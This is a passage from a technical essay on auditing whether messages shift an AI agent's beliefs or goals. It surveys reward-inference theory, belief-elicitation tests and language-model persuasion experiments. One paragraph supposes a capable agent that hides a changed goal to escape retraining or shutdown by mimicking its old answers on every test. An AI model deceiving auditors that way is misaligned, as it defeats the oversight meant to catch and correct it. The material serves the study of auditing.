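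Armstrong and Mindermann split an agent into a reward function and a planner. The planner turns the reward function into a policy, so it includes the agent's beliefs, reasoning and errors. A planner-reward pair is compatible with a policy if the planner, given that reward function, produces that policy. They assume the observer knows the whole policy and the environment perfectly, so further observation would add no information. A state may include the agent's entire history, so the set-up also covers an agent whose next step depends on everything it has read.

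Their first theorem says that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns the policy in question. Behaviour alone therefore puts no restriction on the goal. The theorem also says that for any policy a given planner can produce, some reward function makes the planner produce it.

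Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simple explanations, the usual way to rule out absurd ones that fit the data, does not rule out a planner that ignores its goal. They describe three degenerate pairs of planner and goal, each compatible with any policy π.

| Planner | Reward function | The factory agent on this account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indifferent: returns π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Wants nothing and just behaves this way |
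| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action π takes, 0 for any other | Wants, at each moment, to do exactly what it does |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action π takes, 0 for any other | Dislikes only what it does, and always does it |

Simplicity here means low Kolmogorov complexity, where an object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Applying a planner to its reward function yields the policy, so no compatible pair of planner and reward function can be much simpler than the policy. Each of the three degenerate pairs takes only a few more lines of code than the policy, so all three are close to the simplest possible explanation.

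The argument depends on a reasonable programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the single character 0 encodes the true pair, and no agreed definition of "reasonable" excludes such languages. But changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. Also counting the program's running time doesn't rule out the degenerate pairs. Preferring simple reward functions favours the one that is 0 everywhere, and preferring simple planners favours the greedy one. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but not a mixture that uses the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in others.

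Another rival explanation is less artificial. For any planner, we can define a negative planner that treats a reward function R as the original treats −R. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward then gives the same policy. If the factory agent is competently protecting patients, its behaviour fits equally well with an agent that wants to harm them and always fails. The second description is longer only by the instructions for reversing the two signs.

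Armstrong and Mindermann argue less formally that the pair most people would accept for a human is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify every bias and its size. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would have to include that difference. This argument is a conjecture, and it may not carry over to software. A program that consists of an explicit goal and a search procedure might have a sensible pair as simple as any other. Even then, the sensible pair would be no simpler than the degenerate ones or its own negative.

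### Before and after a message

Suppose an agent follows policy π₀ before it reads a message and π₁ afterward. By the first theorem, for any reward function, one planner turns it into π₀ and another turns it into π₁, so the goal may have stayed fixed while the planner changed. Alternatively, the planner may have stayed greedy while the goal changed, with the reward going from 1 for each action in π₀ to 1 for each action in π₁. Both accounts fit every pair of policies, even one in which the agent does the exact opposite of what it did before.

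The account that keeps the goal fixed covers more than a shift in beliefs, because the new planner might have different beliefs, reason badly or ignore the goal. A change of planner can therefore explain any change in behaviour. The last-action case showed that a change in beliefs cannot explain some changes in a rational agent's behaviour.

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a very similar case. A person acts rationally on a reward function R unless someone has manipulated them, by propaganda for example, in which case they do whatever would maximise a different function, Rᵃ. On one reading, the person is always rational, and their goal switches from R to Rᵃ when they are manipulated. On another, their goal is always R, and the manipulation overrides their planning. A third, stranger reading is that their goal switches and the manipulation also overrides their planning, but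 happens to make them do exactly what the new goal requires. The only combination that doesn't fit is rational planning for R throughout, because then the manipulation would not change the person's behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann propose to detect overriding by regret, which is how much worse the person does, measured by R, than they could have done. This captures what seems wrong with propaganda, but calculating it requires R, and the first two readings differ on what R is. Armstrong and Mindermann also admit that their measure has no natural zero, so merely failing to make an imperfect person fully rational counts as overriding their goal.

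### Normative assumptions

People often agree when they attribute goals to each other, which is an obvious objection. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour. These "normative assumptions", as they call them, concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People share these assumptions only partly. Armstrong and Mindermann cite one study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people disagreed about which choice in a well-known gambling puzzle was rational.

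The objection has more force if it is about prediction. A person might see a colleague fetch a ladder, conclude that she wants the box on the shelf, and correctly predict where she'll put the ladder. No degenerate pair would allow that prediction. The greedy pair is a relabelled list of actions, so an observer who has seen half the actions can't use it to predict the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer has the complete policy and doesn't need to predict anything. For real observers with partial records, the need to predict is a good reason to discard the degenerate pairs. But it doesn't rule out the negated pair, which gives the same predictions as the original in every situation. To rule that pair out, the observer has to assume that agents don't systematically defeat their own goals.

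Another objection is that the degenerate pairs don't reflect how the agent is built. Armstrong and Mindermann partly accept this, and illustrate it with a game of poker in which Alice has a full house and calls instead of folding. She may want Bob's money and call because her cards are probably better than his. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and call because his confident play suggests that he has the winning hand. She wants to win the hand in the first case and lose it in the second, but she calls in both. If Alice is a program, however, one version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is high, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is low. Someone who reads the code can tell the two versions apart, provided that the variable named after the cards really represents the cards. Armstrong and Mindermann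 point out that connecting the symbols inside an agent to things in the world is itself an old problem.

So the observer has to bring in assumptions, and some are much safer than others. Hardly anyone will object to assuming that the factory agent isn't trying to poison patients and failing. Assuming that its goal is whatever its operator assigned is convenient but less safe. An auditor who does so has to treat every later departure from that goal as an error of the planner, and so can never find a goal shift.

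### When the model of the agent is slightly wrong

Most researchers choose a behavioural model, a fixed rule for how a reward function produces a policy, and use it to infer the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what stays ambiguous about the reward under the three most common models. In the first, the agent acts optimally. In the second, Boltzmann rationality, the agent is more likely to take an action the better that action is. In the third, maximal causal entropy, the agent gives up some reward to act more randomly.

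The distance used to compare reward functions runs from 0, when two of them rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they are opposites. It limits how badly an agent could do by one reward function while pursuing the other. If the agent follows one of the two noisy models, and the observer knows its beliefs and discount factor, then every reward function that fits its policy is at distance 0 from the true one. This strong result depends heavily on the assumption of noisy rationality. Under the optimal model, a reward function can fit the policy and still be at a distance above 0 from the true one, because an agent that always takes the best action never reveals how it ranks the others.

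The guarantee disappears if the transition probabilities change at all, even in one state. Whatever policy the observer recorded, some of the reward functions that fit it will be as far apart as possible under the new conditions. The same happens if the discount factor changes, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next.

In the factory example, a shift of one percentage point in a belief is enough to separate two goals that had led to identical behaviour. Suppose a second agent has the original agent's reward plus a bonus of 100 whenever a batch passes the test and a penalty of 900 whenever one fails. If both agents believe that 90% of batches pass, the bonus and penalty cancel on average, since 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 900 = 0, and the agents behave identically. If both believe that 89% pass, the bonus and penalty average −10. The original agent then scores testing at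 about 7 and still tests, while the second scores it at about −3 and ships untested.

A message can move a belief by that much without anyone noticing, and the auditor's behavioural model will then be wrong. Skalse and Abate examined which errors of this kind are harmless. The Boltzmann model tolerates a wrong estimate of how noisy the agent is. It even identifies the right optimal policies for any agent that has some chance of taking every action and is most likely to take the best ones. But none of the three models tolerates any error in the transition probabilities or the discount factor. However small the error, the inferred reward can be at least 0.5 from the true one, which is about as far apart as two unrelated goals. So if a message slightly changes the agent's beliefs and the auditor assumes they stayed the same, the auditor may infer a very different goal.

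These are worst cases, and Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more hopeful in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They too prove that a small error in the model of the agent can cause a huge error in the inferred reward, but their construction distorts the agent's behaviour at exactly the actions the observer recorded, which is unlikely to occur naturally. They then prove that if the agent's policy is strongly log-concave in its reward, the expected error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. Roughly, this condition rules out an agent that turns away from one action as the reward for another rises, then comes back to it as that reward rises further.

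For an agent with false beliefs about transitions, the model's error is in turn at most

2|A|R_max / (1 − γ)² × Δ

where R_max is the largest possible reward, γ is the discount factor (β above), and Δ is the largest gap between the believed and assumed probabilities, summed over next states. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the multiplier is 800. A pass rate of 89% in place of 90% makes Δ equal to 0.02, so the bound is 16. Two policies can hardly differ by more than that under these conditions, so the guarantee is too loose to be of much use to an auditor.

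In experiments by Hong and colleagues, the errors stayed small anyway. One used a grid where an agent had a 30% chance of moving in the wrong direction. The simulated demonstrators underestimated that chance, and the error in the inferred reward grew only gradually as their estimates fell further below 30%. For a spacecraft-landing game, the researchers built a policy from the play of ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. The inferred reward was more accurate when the assumed model was closer to this policy.

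Each experiment had a single unknown number to recover, either the reward for reaching a goal or the position of the landing pad, and Hong and colleagues assumed that only one value would fit. Skalse and Abate criticise that assumption because it fails in most real cases. Which result an auditor should rely on depends on how many goals the agent might have. If the only candidates are the goal the operator assigned and one that someone tried to plant through a known message, the problem resembles the landing-pad experiment, and a roughly accurate model of the agent's beliefs may be enough. If the agent could have come to want anything at all, even a very accurate model may not be enough.

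## Tests designed to separate beliefs from goals

An auditor who can set up situations for an agent learns more than one who only reads its records. Well-chosen situations reveal the agent's goal if the auditor already knows its beliefs, or its beliefs if the auditor already knows its goal. Economists have also found methods that work when neither is known, but these need other assumptions.

### Fixing the agent's beliefs

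The simplest test gives the agent a batch with a known chance of contamination. Suppose the auditor collects 1,000 batches, lets the agent check laboratory records showing that 100 are contaminated, and draws one at random, so the chance is 10%. An agent whose belief about its own batch rose to 30%, but whose goal is unchanged, will ship this one because its threshold is still 20%. The agent with the shifted goal will hold it, because its new values of 7.8 and −120 put its break-even point at 7.8 / (7.8 + 120), or about 6%. The two agents now choose differently because the auditor has fixed the probability.

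This works only if the agent accepts the records and cares about these batches as it does about its own. A message that made it distrust laboratories could also make it hold the batches. In *Belief identification by proxy*, Tsakas (2023) reviews older methods of asking people what they would choose if the states had specified probabilities, and finds them cumbersome because the choices are hypothetical. With a software agent, the auditor can actually create the situation, or at least simulate it convincingly.

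When an agent plans ahead, the auditor also has to separate what an action is worth in itself from what it leads to. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that two sufficiently different environments are enough. They assume that the agent is noisily rational, that its reward function is the same in both environments, and that the observer knows its discount factor, its level of noise and the transition probabilities it acts on. With only one environment, reward shaping leaves v(*s*), the total the agent expects from each state onward, completely open. Whatever values the observer chooses, exactly one reward function will fit both them and the policy:

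r(*s*, *a*) = log π(*a* | *s*) + v(*s*) − β Σ p(*s′* | *s*, *a*) v(*s′*), summed over all next states *s′*

The second environment gives another equation of this form for the same r, and most choices of v that fit one equation will not fit the other.

In the laboratory example, the original agent gets −1 for testing and 10 if the batch is then certified, while the shaped agent gets 7.1 for the act of testing. Both get 5 for shipping untested. If 90% of batches pass, the natural log of the original agent's ratio of testing to shipping untested is −1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 2.1, so it tests about eight times as often as it ships untested. The shaped agent's log ratio is also 7.1 − 5 = 2.1.

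The auditor now arranges for only 30% of batches to pass, and makes sure that both agents know it. The original agent's figure drops to −1 + 0.9 × 0.3 × 10 − 5 = −3.3, while the shaped agent's stays at 2.1. The drop equals 0.9 × (0.9 − 0.3) × v(certified), so the original agent's drop of 5.4 means it values a certified batch at 10, and the shaped agent, whose figure didn't drop, values one at 0. Subtraction then gives each agent's reward for testing.

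Some pairs of environments can't identify the agent's reward. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a pair fails if one reward shaping that makes no difference in the first environment and another that makes no difference in the second both lead to the same wrong reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact condition for a pair to succeed. In the earlier example with ten states and four actions, there are 40 equations for 20 unknown state values, and the equations must determine all but one of these values. One remains undetermined because a constant can be added to every reward.

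Using two environments also lets the auditor check whether a single reward function can explain both policies. In that example, the two policies contain 60 independent numbers, but the reward function has only 39 once we ignore the constant, so one reward function can't fit every possible pair of policies. If no reward function fits both, either the agent's goal changed between the two environments or the auditor has assumed something false.

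Cao and colleagues warn that the inferred value can be unstable in practice. Suppose the auditor's measurement of the drop in the laboratory example is off by 0.1. If the pass rates are 90% and 30%, the inferred value of a certified batch will be off by about 0.2. If they are 90% and 89%, it will be off by 11, more than the value itself.

Assuming that the reward stays the same can also mislead the auditor. For the earlier agent that was rewarded for passes and not for testing, a test is worth 7.1 at the first pass rate and 1.7 at the second. The original agent's value drops by the same 5.4, so the auditor would confuse the two. The auditor could tell them apart by adding a delay. If certified batches must wait six extra steps before shipping, testing is worth −1 + 0.9 × 0.9⁷ × 10, or about 3.3, to the original agent, which now mostly ships untested. Testing is still worth 7.1 to the agent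 rewarded for passes, so it keeps testing.

### Working back from a known goal

In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025) made the reverse inference, from an assumed goal to beliefs. They calculated the best mix of serves to the receiver's left, right and body, and found that it would significantly raise most elite servers' chance of winning a service game. If the goal is fixed, false beliefs about which serves work could explain why servers don't use that mix, but so could poor calculation.

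Rawat and Rust note that recovering the servers' beliefs also required restrictions on the form those beliefs could take. Knowing the goal isn't enough to determine the beliefs when there is only one environment. In the ten-state example, 360 transition probabilities are still unknown, and there are only 30 numbers to determine them.

An auditor who can change the environment many times can collect more data instead of relying on those restrictions. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) showed how to recover the causal model that an agent acts as if it believes, which describes what causes what and how strongly. They assume that the auditor knows the agent's utility function, can intervene on the relevant variables, and tells the agent about each intervention. The auditor would find the factory agent's belief about its batch as follows.

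1. Offer the agent its own batch and record its choice. Suppose it holds.
2. Use the known goal to find a situation in which it would do the opposite. A batch that is certainly clean will do, since shipping it is worth 10.
3. Mix the two situations. Tell the agent that it has its own batch with probability *q*, and that otherwise someone has swapped it for the clean one.
4. Vary *q* to find the point at which the agent switches from shipping to holding. There is only one, because the expected utility of shipping changes in a straight line as *q* changes. Richens and Everitt estimate it by drawing many values of *q* at random and counting how often the agent makes each choice.
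5. Set the expected utilities of shipping and holding equal at that point, and solve for the belief.

Suppose the agent switches at *q* = 2/3. The expected utility E of shipping its own batch then satisfies 2/3 × E + 1/3 × 10 = 0, so E is −5. With a probability *p* of contamination, shipping is worth 10 − 50*p*, so *p* is 30%. If the agent had shipped its own batch in the first step, the auditor would have mixed in a contaminated batch instead. In that case, an agent that puts the chance of contamination at 10% would switch at *q* = 8/9.

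The auditor can also find out what the agent thinks causes contamination by repeating this measurement under different interventions. For example, the auditor might measure the agent's belief once with the refrigerator off and once with it on. If the two figures differ, the agent is acting as if refrigeration affects contamination.

Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all decision problems of the kind they study, an agent that chooses optimally under every such intervention reveals the true causal model of everything that affects its utility. If the agent falls slightly short of the best choice, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to the shortfall. Levine points out that the theorem doesn't show whether the agent represents this model internally.

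Richens and Everitt's proof doesn't cover decisions that affect the variables utility depends on, so it excludes an agent that can sterilise its batch. They expect the result to extend to such cases. The theorem also applies only to agents that do well under every intervention, which an agent with false beliefs will not. The calculation in the fifth step still recovers a false belief, as long as the agent maximises the known utility function and accepts the stated value of *q*.

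But if the message has changed the agent's goal, an auditor who assumes the old goal will misread the result. The agent still gives contamination a 10% chance, but it now values a clean shipment at only 7.8. It switches at *q* ≈ 0.61, and the auditor wrongly calculates that it gives contamination a 33% chance.

*General agents contain world models* (2025), a follow-up by Richens, Everitt and colleagues, deals with agents that plan over many steps. The auditor assigns the agent's goal, so the goal is known. In Levine's summary, if an agent can pursue a large enough family of such goals, an auditor can estimate the transition probabilities of its environment from its policy alone. When the goals chain together *n* subgoals, the error in each probability shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, even for an agent that usually fails.

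An assigned goal can reveal an agent's probability estimate. Suppose the auditor tells the factory agent to send 100 batches to the laboratory and to choose in advance whether to aim for more than *k* passes or at most *k*. An agent that expects 90% of batches to pass will choose "more than *k*" when *k* is 89 or less, and "at most *k*" when *k* is 90 or more.

Real agents are better at some things than others, so *World Models in Pieces* (2026) certifies one transition at a time. It uses goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition, much as success in the laboratory task depends only on the pass rate. All of these tests need an agent that adopts the goals it is given. An agent that has acquired a different terminal goal may follow the auditor's instructions only when doing so serves that goal.

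### When neither is known

An auditor who knows neither the agent's goal nor its beliefs could ask it how likely contamination is, and pay it more the closer its answer is to the truth. Tsakas proves that no payment scheme can guarantee an honest answer if the agent has a stake in the state. Each answer earns a payment that depends on the state, so choosing an answer means choosing a bet. Two agents with different beliefs but the same preferences among bets will give the same answer, so at least one of them isn't reporting its belief.

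In 2019, the economist Jay Lu proposed a solution that uses how an agent's choices vary as it receives information. It relies on the fact that a rational agent's new estimate, averaged over all the results it might see, must equal its old one.

Suppose a quick test flags 90% of contaminated batches and 10% of clean ones. The agent with the shifted belief and the agent with the shifted goal will both hold flagged batches and ship the rest. But the agent that gives contamination a 30% chance expects the test to flag 34% of batches (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1), while the agent that gives it a 10% chance expects 18%. If each agent is right about its own batches, the first will hold 34% of them and the second 18%.

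Tsakas considers Lu's method very promising, but notes that it may need a large number of choices. That is less of a problem with software, which an auditor can run thousands of times. The method also requires test results to arrive as often as the agent expects, which is a more serious problem for detecting the effects of persuasion. Suppose the true contamination rate is 10% and a message has convinced the agent that it is 30%. Flags will still appear on 18% of batches. An auditor who relies on that frequency will conclude that the agent believes 10%, and will attribute its refusal to ship untested batches to a new goal rather than to the lie it believed.

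Tsakas's own method adds a second uncertain fact, which he calls a proxy. The proxy must be related to the state and have known odds, and once the agent knows the state, it must not care about the proxy. One of his examples is a medical opinion that may have come from an expert or a charlatan.

Suppose an inspector reports that the medicine batch is contaminated. The auditor tells the agent that, given this report, there is a 50% chance that the inspector never opened the batch and was guessing. If he did open it, he was 21 times as likely to report contamination in a contaminated batch as in a clean one. The auditor asks the agent how likely it is that the inspector guessed if the batch is contaminated, and how likely it is if the batch is clean.

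Bets can reveal how likely the agent thinks it is that the inspector guessed, both if the batch is contaminated and if it is clean. For the contaminated case, the auditor offers the agent a choice between two bets. One gives it an hour of computing time if the batch is contaminated and the inspector guessed. The other gives it an hour if the batch is contaminated and a wheel lands on a winning number. The agent can win either bet only if the batch is contaminated, so the value it places on an hour in that case is the same for both bets and cancels out. When the agent is indifferent between the bets, the wheel's chance of winning equals the agent's actual probability that the inspector guessed, given contamination. A second pair of bets does the same for a clean batch.

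If an agent's own estimate of the probability of contamination is 30%, it will keep that estimate if the inspector guessed. If he looked, the odds rise from 3:7 to 63:7, which is a probability of 90%. Since guessing and looking are equally likely, the probability that the batch is contaminated and he guessed is 0.15, and the probability that it is contaminated and he looked is 0.45. So if the batch is contaminated, the probability that he guessed is 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25. If the batch is clean, the probability that he guessed is 0.35 / 0.40 = 0.875.

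The auditor sees only the answers 0.25 and 0.875, and has to work backward. Let *x* be the agent's probability of contamination after hearing the report. The two answers, weighted by *x* and 1 − *x*, must average to the known 50%:

0.25*x* + 0.875(1 − *x*) = 0.5

This gives *x* = 0.6. The probability that the batch is contaminated and the inspector guessed is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. Dividing by the 0.5 chance that he guessed gives 30%, the probability of contamination the agent would assign without an informative report. The table shows the same calculation for a belief of 10%.

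| | Agent that believes 30% | Agent that believes 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the inspector guessed, if contaminated | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Chance that he guessed, if clean | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| Contamination, given the report (*x*) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Contaminated and guessed | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Contamination, given that he guessed | 30% | 10% |

The auditor can do this calculation without knowing the figure of 21. Once the auditor knows the agent's belief, the agent's ordinary choices determine its utilities, apart from the overall scale and a constant in each state. If the agent has started to hold its batch and the method gives 30%, its choices fit the old utilities and only its belief has shifted. If the method still gives 10%, its goal has shifted.

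Tsakas compares this to using instrumental variables in statistics, where researchers replace implausible assumptions with ones easier to defend. Choices can sometimes refute the new assumptions, but they can't verify them.

One of these assumptions is that the agent has no stake in the proxy. Suppose an hour of computing time is worth twice as much to the agent if the inspector guessed, because it would use the time to recheck his other reports. The agent that believes 30% then answers 0.4 and about 0.93, and the method gives 65%.

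The method also assumes that the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule, and that a report it knows to be a guess doesn't change its belief. If a vivid report keeps the agent worried even after it learns that the inspector guessed, the method will measure that worried belief instead of the one it held before the report. Tsakas says the method can be adapted to agents that don't follow Bayes's rule, but only with extra data on how they update.

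A subtler difficulty is that the 50% has to be the agent's estimate of the chance of a guess after it has heard the report. If the agent takes it as the chance before the report, its answers will depend only on how often guessers and real inspectors report contamination, and not on its own belief. Suppose guessers report contamination half the time, and real inspectors report it for 94.5% of contaminated batches and 4.5% of clean ones. The calculation then gives 51% whatever the agent believes.

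A randomised treatment avoids this confusion. Tsakas's main example is the woman whose husband is paralysed. A coin toss decides whether he gets a new drug or a placebo, and she doesn't learn which. She might think there is an 80% chance he got the drug if he recovers, and a 40% chance if he doesn't. The same calculation would then show that she gives him a 10% chance of recovering without the drug. In the factory, a coin toss could decide whether someone sterilises the batch. The test would then work only if the agent were indifferent to sterilisation itself, which it wouldn't be if it thought the process weakened the medicine.

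### Beliefs that training doesn't reveal

Richens and Everitt's method requires an agent's responses to a wide range of interventions, but an observer has often seen the agent only in its training environment. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) asked what such an observer can predict about the agent's choices elsewhere. They assume that the observer knows the agent's goal and that the agent has correct beliefs about what each decision does in the training environment. Even then, the agent's behaviour there may not be enough to establish what it believes about a new environment.

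In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments to try to produce as many good outcomes as possible. In training, two in five patients have good blood pressure. Treatment 1 works for all of those patients and Treatment 0 for half. The AI is then deployed to patients who also take a second drug, which gives them all good blood pressure.

The agent's preferred treatment will depend on what it believes about the other three in five patients, whom nobody has ever observed with good blood pressure. If it believes that, once they have good blood pressure, Treatment 1 would work for all of them and Treatment 0 for none, it would expect success rates of 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 for Treatment 1 and 0.2 for Treatment 0. If it believes the opposite, it would expect 0.4 for Treatment 1 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 for Treatment 0. Both beliefs fit everything the agent did in training.

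Bellot and colleagues express this as two worst cases. The AI's expected gain from choosing Treatment 1 over Treatment 0 could be as low as −0.4, and its expected gain from the reverse choice could be as low as −0.8. The observer could rule out a treatment only if one of these figures were above zero. Without the training data, both figures would be −1, so the data narrows the possibilities, but not enough to rule out either treatment.

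The result depends on how common the new condition was in training. If nine in ten patients had had good blood pressure and responded at the same rates, the gain from Treatment 1 would be between 0.35 and 0.55. The observer could then be sure that the AI would choose it.

This ambiguity can lead an observer to report a goal shift that never happened. In training, the AI prefers Treatment 1, which succeeds with 60% of all patients, compared with 40% for Treatment 0. Suppose it reads a message about the second drug and switches to Treatment 0. The AI may have believed all along that Treatment 0 was better for most patients with good blood pressure, and learned from the message only that its patients now have good blood pressure. An observer who thinks Treatment 1 works best for all such patients may instead conclude that the AI no longer wants patients to recover. To discover the AI's belief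 in advance, the auditor would have had to test it on patients with artificially good blood pressure.

### Testing copies from before and after a message

An auditor can save everything that determines a software agent's behaviour, including its history, its notes and the model's internal numbers, and start as many copies as necessary from that point. Some copies read the message, and others read a neutral text of the same length, in case length alone affects their choices. Each copy then takes only one test, so that no test can influence another. An experimenter can't return a person to the state they were in before reading a message, and so has to compare different people or test the same people twice.

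For the medicine batch, the auditor could combine the test with known odds and the proxy method. They would give these results:

| | Before the message | After a belief shift | After a goal shift | After both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choice about its own batch | Ships | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Ships batches with known odds of contamination up to | 20% | 20% | 6% | 6% |
| Belief from the proxy method | 10% | 30% | 10% | 30% |

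The two tests depend on different assumptions, so agreement between them is evidence for their shared conclusion. The auditor can also check them against the mixing procedure. If someone may have swapped the agent's own batch for a clean one, the agent switches at *q* ≈ 0.67 after the belief shift, 0.61 after the goal shift and 0.20 after both. If the measured switching point doesn't match the results of the two tests, at least one of the assumptions is wrong.

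Comparing copies also makes some errors less harmful. One example is the agent that values computing time twice as much when the inspector guessed. If it did so both before and after the message, the proxy method would measure a rise in belief from 10% to 30% as a rise from 25% to 65%. Both measurements are too high, but the auditor can still see that the belief rose. If the message itself caused the agent to value computing time this way, the comparison would show a rise from 10% to 25% even though the agent's belief had not changed.

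A test can also shift the agent. An inspector's report of contamination might alarm the agent as much as the original message did. Copies that never saw the message would then become as cautious as those that did, and the auditor would find no difference between them. Using a new copy for each test doesn't prevent this, because the shift happens within a single test. The auditor could repeat the test with an inspector who reports that the batch is clean, since the calculation works for either report. If the two versions give different estimates of the agent's beliefs, the test is probably affecting the agent.

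The agent may also hide a new goal if it expects the auditor to retrain it or shut it down for having one. The agent with the shifted goal could ship batches with known odds up to 20% and give 0.25 and 0.875 as its answers about the inspector. The auditor would conclude that it had only become more worried about contamination. More consistency checks wouldn't expose a capable agent, because it could work out what an agent with the old goal and a 30% belief would do in each test, and do the same.

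Prizes make honest answers worthwhile only if the agent cares more about the prize than about what the auditor concludes. The auditor would already have to know a good deal about what the agent values to choose a large enough prize.

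## Experiments that expose language models to persuasion and pressure

In many experiments, researchers give a language model arguments, complaints or another agent's transcript, then have it answer a question or continue a task. Most of these experiments compare the model's answers or actions before and after, but few include the steps needed to tell whether a belief or a goal changed.

### Stated positions and actions

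Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked a model each question twice, before and after ten rounds of conversation. In the persuasion condition, a second model argued for the other side using one assigned technique. Half of the 60 questions were moral dilemmas, and the other half were requests that one of the two models would answer and the other would refuse as unsafe. To measure behaviour as well as opinion, the researchers gave the model a task and a set of tools, and its choice of tool implied a side, much as booking a vegan restaurant suggests a view about eating meat.

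The table below gives the results for GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in 2025. The middle column shows how far the model moved on average from its first answer, on a 100-point scale of agreement.

| Technique | Stated positions that changed | Movement in agreement | Actions that changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information | 72.7% | 29.4 points | 43.3% |
| Empathy | 65.7% | 27.0 points | 41.7% |
| Views of high-status people | 64.4% | 31.4 points | 41.1% |
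| Social norms | 62.9% | 32.7 points | 43.9% |
| Values | 60.8% | 35.6 points | 40.0% |
| Free debate | 54.7% | 29.2 points | 40.6% |

Information changed the most answers, but appeals to values moved GPT-5 furthest on the scale of agreement, and the technique made almost no difference to its actions. When Geng and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet together, they found no effect of technique on behaviour (p = 0.98). These results are no reason to read the first row as belief shifts and the row for values as goal shifts.

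Even a clear difference between the rows wouldn't have shown whether goals or beliefs had shifted, because the type of argument doesn't determine which of them it changes. Facts about patients' suffering can change how much an agent cares about the patients, and an appeal to values can change a belief, such as what the agent thinks the other party wants to hear.

The larger problem is that Geng and colleagues define a stated belief as a stated preference on a statement or proposition, so their "beliefs" include moral and political positions, which depend on goals as well as on beliefs in the narrower sense. Suppose GPT-5 first refuses a request and then, after ten rounds, agrees to answer it. The study would count this change in the same percentage whether GPT-5 had concluded that the request was harmless, come to care less about the harm, or just given in to a persistent partner.

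Stated positions are also a poor guide to actions. When given information meant to persuade it, Claude 4 Sonnet changed 27.2% of its stated positions but 37.8% of its actions. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) found something similar in groups of agents that argued about 55 policy statements. Persuaded agents rarely mentioned their changes of stance in their posts, but the changes showed up when the agents were questioned directly.

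Geng and colleagues came closer to isolating the role of information in a second set of experiments, where nobody tried to persuade the models. Each model read long political texts and then answered survey questions on subjects like gun control. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its stated positions and 23.3% of its actions, the largest change in stated positions of the six models. For a few texts and questions, the researchers then blanked out the sentences most relevant to each question. With the 200 most relevant sentences missing from conservative texts, Grok 4's answers still shifted in 90% of cases, the same as with the full text. Geng and colleagues conclude that specific information was not the main cause. But the 200 sentences alone also shifted its answers in 90% of cases, so for these texts either part was enough. The rest of the text could have supplied a new value, or a cue about what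 kind of answer the user expected.

### Persuasion carried into unrelated work

A before-and-after comparison also needs a baseline, because models change their answers for reasons other than persuasion. In *Persuasion Propagation* (2026), Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues asked small models for their stance on controversial claims, asked again after an intervention, and asked a third time after eight unrelated questions. With no persuasion tactic, gpt-4.1-nano switched sides and kept the new stance in 52% of trials. The five tactics raised this to between 63% and 69%. For llama-3.1-8b, the baseline was 87%, and every tactic lowered it.

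In the main experiment, each agent worked on either a hard programming problem or a piece of web research, such as finding ways to help a friend stop smoking. Before the task, one group of agents had no conversation, another had a neutral one, and a third faced a persuasive argument against its own stance. The conversations were unrelated to the task. The neutral and persuasive conversations had the same number of turns, and both required the agent to commit to a position.

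Agents in the persuasive group spent 56% longer on web research and visited 16% more sites than agents in the neutral group. However, the results from the group that had no conversation cast doubt on persuasion as the cause.

| Average per run | No conversation | Neutral | Persuasive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time on web research | 83 s | 61 s | 96 s |
| Sites visited | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Time on programming | 23 s | 57 s | 28 s |

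The neutral group differed from the others on all three measures. Within the persuasive group, agents that had changed their stance behaved much like those that hadn't, and Jeong and colleagues found no reliable link between how easily an agent was persuaded and how much its later work changed. The change in the agents' work therefore doesn't seem to have come from the new stance.

They also assigned beliefs directly, without persuasion. Just before the research task, a prefilled text made the agent believe a claim, disbelieve it or remain neutral, with 250 runs for each condition. Agents assigned to believe the claim made 3.2 searches and opened 4.4 different pages on average. Those assigned to disbelieve it made 4.4 searches and opened 5.2 pages, close to the neutral group's 4.3 and 5.3.

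Assigning beliefs avoids the question of whether persuasion worked, but the beliefs were again opinions on controversial questions with no objectively correct answer. One was that individuals should take responsibility for their own online privacy without excessive government mandates. Accepting that claim, whether as a fact or as a value, gives an agent no reason to search less about smoking. The drop in searches looks more like a change in effort, which belongs to the planner and not to the agent's goal or its beliefs about the task.

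### Teaching a model one fact

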